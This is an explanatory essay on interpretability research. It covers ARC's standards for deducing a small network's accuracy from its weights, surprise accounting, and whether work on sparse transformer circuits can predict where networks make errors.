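ARC treats an explanation of a network's performance as an estimate of its accuracy deduced from its weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* contrasts deduction with sampling, using the example of a network that outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling would lead to the conclusion that the network always outputs 1, whereas a deductive estimate would count only the hundred checked outputs if there were no structural reason to expect the pattern to continue. By this standard, a list of explained errors is evidence only about the inputs it covers.

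One way to judge a deductive estimate is to check whether it matches random sampling, meaning that its error is no larger for the same amount of computing. The expected squared error of sampling n random inputs is the variance of the output divided by n. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 random inputs typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. For the ten-parameter network, a handful of operations gave an estimate as precise as tens of thousands of samples would. One estimate can be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions of the network.

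The other standard is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* measures in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first part counts the coincidences in the explanation. The second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still is given the explanation. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

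| Patterns noticed | Explanation | Remaining | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| the last gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| also, how the AND and OR gates correspond | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

The last row shows that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. One half is therefore true for any input, so the OR of the two is always true. Checking all 256 inputs would also prove this, but wouldn't show why. The bit counts depend on what one expected beforehand. For example, noticing the OR gate takes 1 bit only if AND and OR were equally likely.

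For the ten-parameter network, ARC counted about 40 bits of surprise in the explanation: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing the coefficients in the regions with one active unit, and 22 for the near-equality of p and q in the other two regions. The comparisons seem to follow from the sizes already checked, which would reduce the total to about 36. ARC calls an explanation a full understanding if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. The explanation plausibly meets this standard even at 40 bits, because training probably had to make p and q nearly equal.

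Neither standard requires a proof. ARC discusses work by Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others, who proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models. Checking every input gave the tightest bound but the longest proof, and shorter proofs gave looser bounds. A proof has to allow for the worst way parts of the network could interact, even if they don't interact that way. For its own estimate, ARC assumed that parts are unrelated unless a connection is known. This estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did, but it has no guarantee. So a short global account of a larger network may have to be less exact than explanations of single errors can be.

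### Why checking every region stops counting

ARC analysed the ten-parameter network's regions almost one by one. ARC accepts this as understanding for six regions but wouldn't for a much deeper network, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. The total surprise would then far exceed the number of bits in the weights, which is an upper bound on the amount of optimisation used to select them.

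AlgZoo's 432-parameter network has 13,824 bits of weights if each weight takes 32 bits. An explanation that used one bit per region would be longer than the weights if it covered more than 13,824 regions. The network reads ten numbers and updates 16 hidden units after each one, so there are 160 places where a ReLU can be on or off. The trained network described earlier, with 64 hidden units and five features, had more than two million regions. Listing every region would also take far more computing than sampling.

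### The 32-parameter and 432-parameter networks

All three networks have the same task and design, but the larger ones read longer sequences:

| Parameters | Hidden units | Numbers read | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version | ARC's understanding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | full |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | more or less full |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | incomplete |

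For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every region separately. This produced two estimates of the network's accuracy that needed different amounts of computing, and the method roughly matched sampling. ARC is less certain that this amounts to fully understanding the network.

In the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for hidden units that compute something recognisable and found five. The last column gives their approximate values after the network has read 3, 1, 4 and 2:

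| Unit | What it approximately computes | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | the largest number before the latest one | 4 |
| 4 | how much the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | the maximum minus the latest number | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| 6 | the same, leaving out the number just before the latest | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 1 | the same, leaving out the number two places before the latest | 4 − 2 = 2 |

Units 6 and 1 are useful for finding the second-largest number. If the two largest numbers are 4 and 3, leaving out the 4 lowers the maximum to 3, while leaving out any other number keeps it at 4. The maximum counts as 0 if all the numbers are negative.

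ARC then built a network that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima, but it needs 22 hidden units. The trained network has 16, and most of them have no known counterpart in the network ARC built. Five of the trained network's units have known descriptions, but these are approximate, and ARC hasn't worked out how the approximation errors affect the answers. Most of the other 11 units have many strong connections, which makes them hard to isolate.

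The network gets about one sequence in 21 wrong. Software can compute the exact region formula for any of those sequences almost instantly, but ARC still has no adequate way to deduce the overall error rate from the weights. It has publicly challenged others to design a deductive method that matches sampling on this network. ARC considers this easier than reaching a full understanding by the standard of surprise accounting, but would call such a method a major breakthrough for most of the larger AlgZoo models.

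### Later work in 2026

Readers soon responded to the challenge in ARC's post. One found that the signals into units 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. Martin Keane sorted the hidden units into groups, including "comparators", and studied when the comparators switch off. If the largest number comes before the second-largest, each possible gap between the two switches off a different set of comparators. If the second-largest comes first, the largest switches them all off.

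Keane then applied the region formula to whole groups of sequences that share the order and spacing of their two largest numbers. This grouping could lead to a much shorter account than a list of regions. Keane wrote that it did not fully explain the network, and neither reader deduced the network's accuracy from its weights.

ARC itself has made more progress on untrained networks. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of an ordinary layered network with random weights without running the network. The method passes summary statistics, such as means and correlations, from layer to layer. For wide networks it is more accurate than sampling, but ARC says it breaks down as depth grows. ARC has opened a contest to find better methods.

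Training adds structure that random weights don't have, and this structure is harder to deal with. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC writes that they don't yet fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type". The researcher adds that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be a huge red flag.

### Accurate summaries that miss the errors

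A short description of a network can be accurate on nearly every input and still predict none of its errors. "It picks the smaller number" describes the ten-parameter network correctly on all but one input in 13,000, and the exceptions are its errors. ARC could locate them only by measuring how far p and q were from equal.

This matters for how researchers test global accounts. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) studied a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula with up to five variables can be true. They concluded that its first layer parses the clauses and its second evaluates the formula under different assignments of true and false. They also proposed that each step of such a description should match the corresponding part of the network on all but a small share of inputs, and that replacing part of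 the network with its description should rarely change the answer.

Those tests are much stricter than comparing final answers, and they guard against a description that matches the network's answers but not how it computes them. But the network was right on 99.76% of test formulas, so a program that solved every formula correctly would agree with it 99.76% of the time without predicting any of its mistakes. To be informative about the mistakes, a description has to mispredict the network's output much less often than the network misclassifies formulas, or at least be tested separately on the formulas the network gets wrong.

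Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the search for short descriptions. Their method, MIPS, converts small recurrent networks into Python programs and solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. They designed it to produce programs that perform the task, which a program can do without reproducing the network's mistakes.

### Predicting failures from a circuit

The best evidence that a partial account can predict errors comes from larger networks that OpenAI trained to be easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be 0, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller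 than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit that does this has only 12 nodes (single units or channels) and nine connections. In the first layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first unit to find the opening mark. It then copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark. The circuit still works when the rest of the network is frozen at its average activations, and removing the circuit severely harms performance.

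A second circuit, for closing lists, was more useful for finding errors. The network has to write one closing bracket after a flat list and two after a nested one. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting. With a made-up threshold of 0.07, this is how such a rule would behave:

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Answer |
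| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | flat (right) |
| short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | nested (right) |
| long nested list | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | flat (wrong) |
| flat list after a comment with three open brackets | 4 | 30 | 0.13 | nested (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted two kinds of error from the circuit and confirmed both. Unmatched brackets in a comment made the network end a flat list with two closing brackets, and long nested lists made it write only one. The long lists also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability, so that weakness wasn't limited to sparse ones.

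A list of explained errors could have led to the same discovery, but only if some of those errors had involved long lists or misleading comments. The circuit predicts kinds of input on which the network tends to fail, but it doesn't predict every failure or how common failures are. Gao and colleagues are only "reasonably confident" of the mechanism, and they worked it out for this task. As the XOR networks showed, more than one circuit may also pass the same tests.

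The approach also took about a day of a researcher's time per circuit, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts of the models remain uninterpreted. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

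### When explaining single errors is enough

Many purposes don't require an explanation of the whole network. If a spam filter blocks someone's email, that person wants to know why it blocked that email, and the region formula and a sufficient reason answer that question. Some explanations of single errors, such as the sufficient reason for A, also cover many other inputs.

A global account would also be less useful for most real data than for AlgZoo. Most real data has no rule that gives the right labels, so even a perfect description of the network wouldn't show which of its answers are wrong. An investigator would still need labelled examples, and might learn more by explaining the network's errors on them and looking for patterns.

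Gao and colleagues accept a version of this argument for large language models. They think understanding such a model on everything it was trained on would take too many resources, and suggest concentrating on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. They also think capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

ARC expects something similar. The explanations it is looking for may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since they are meant for an algorithm that would use them to estimate how the network behaves. If "understanding" means that a person can follow the explanation, ARC could succeed completely without anyone understanding the network.

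Explaining individual errors is not enough when the important errors are rare and haven't happened yet. Someone who tested the ten-parameter network on 10,000 random pairs would have about a 46% chance of finding no errors, and would then have nothing to explain.
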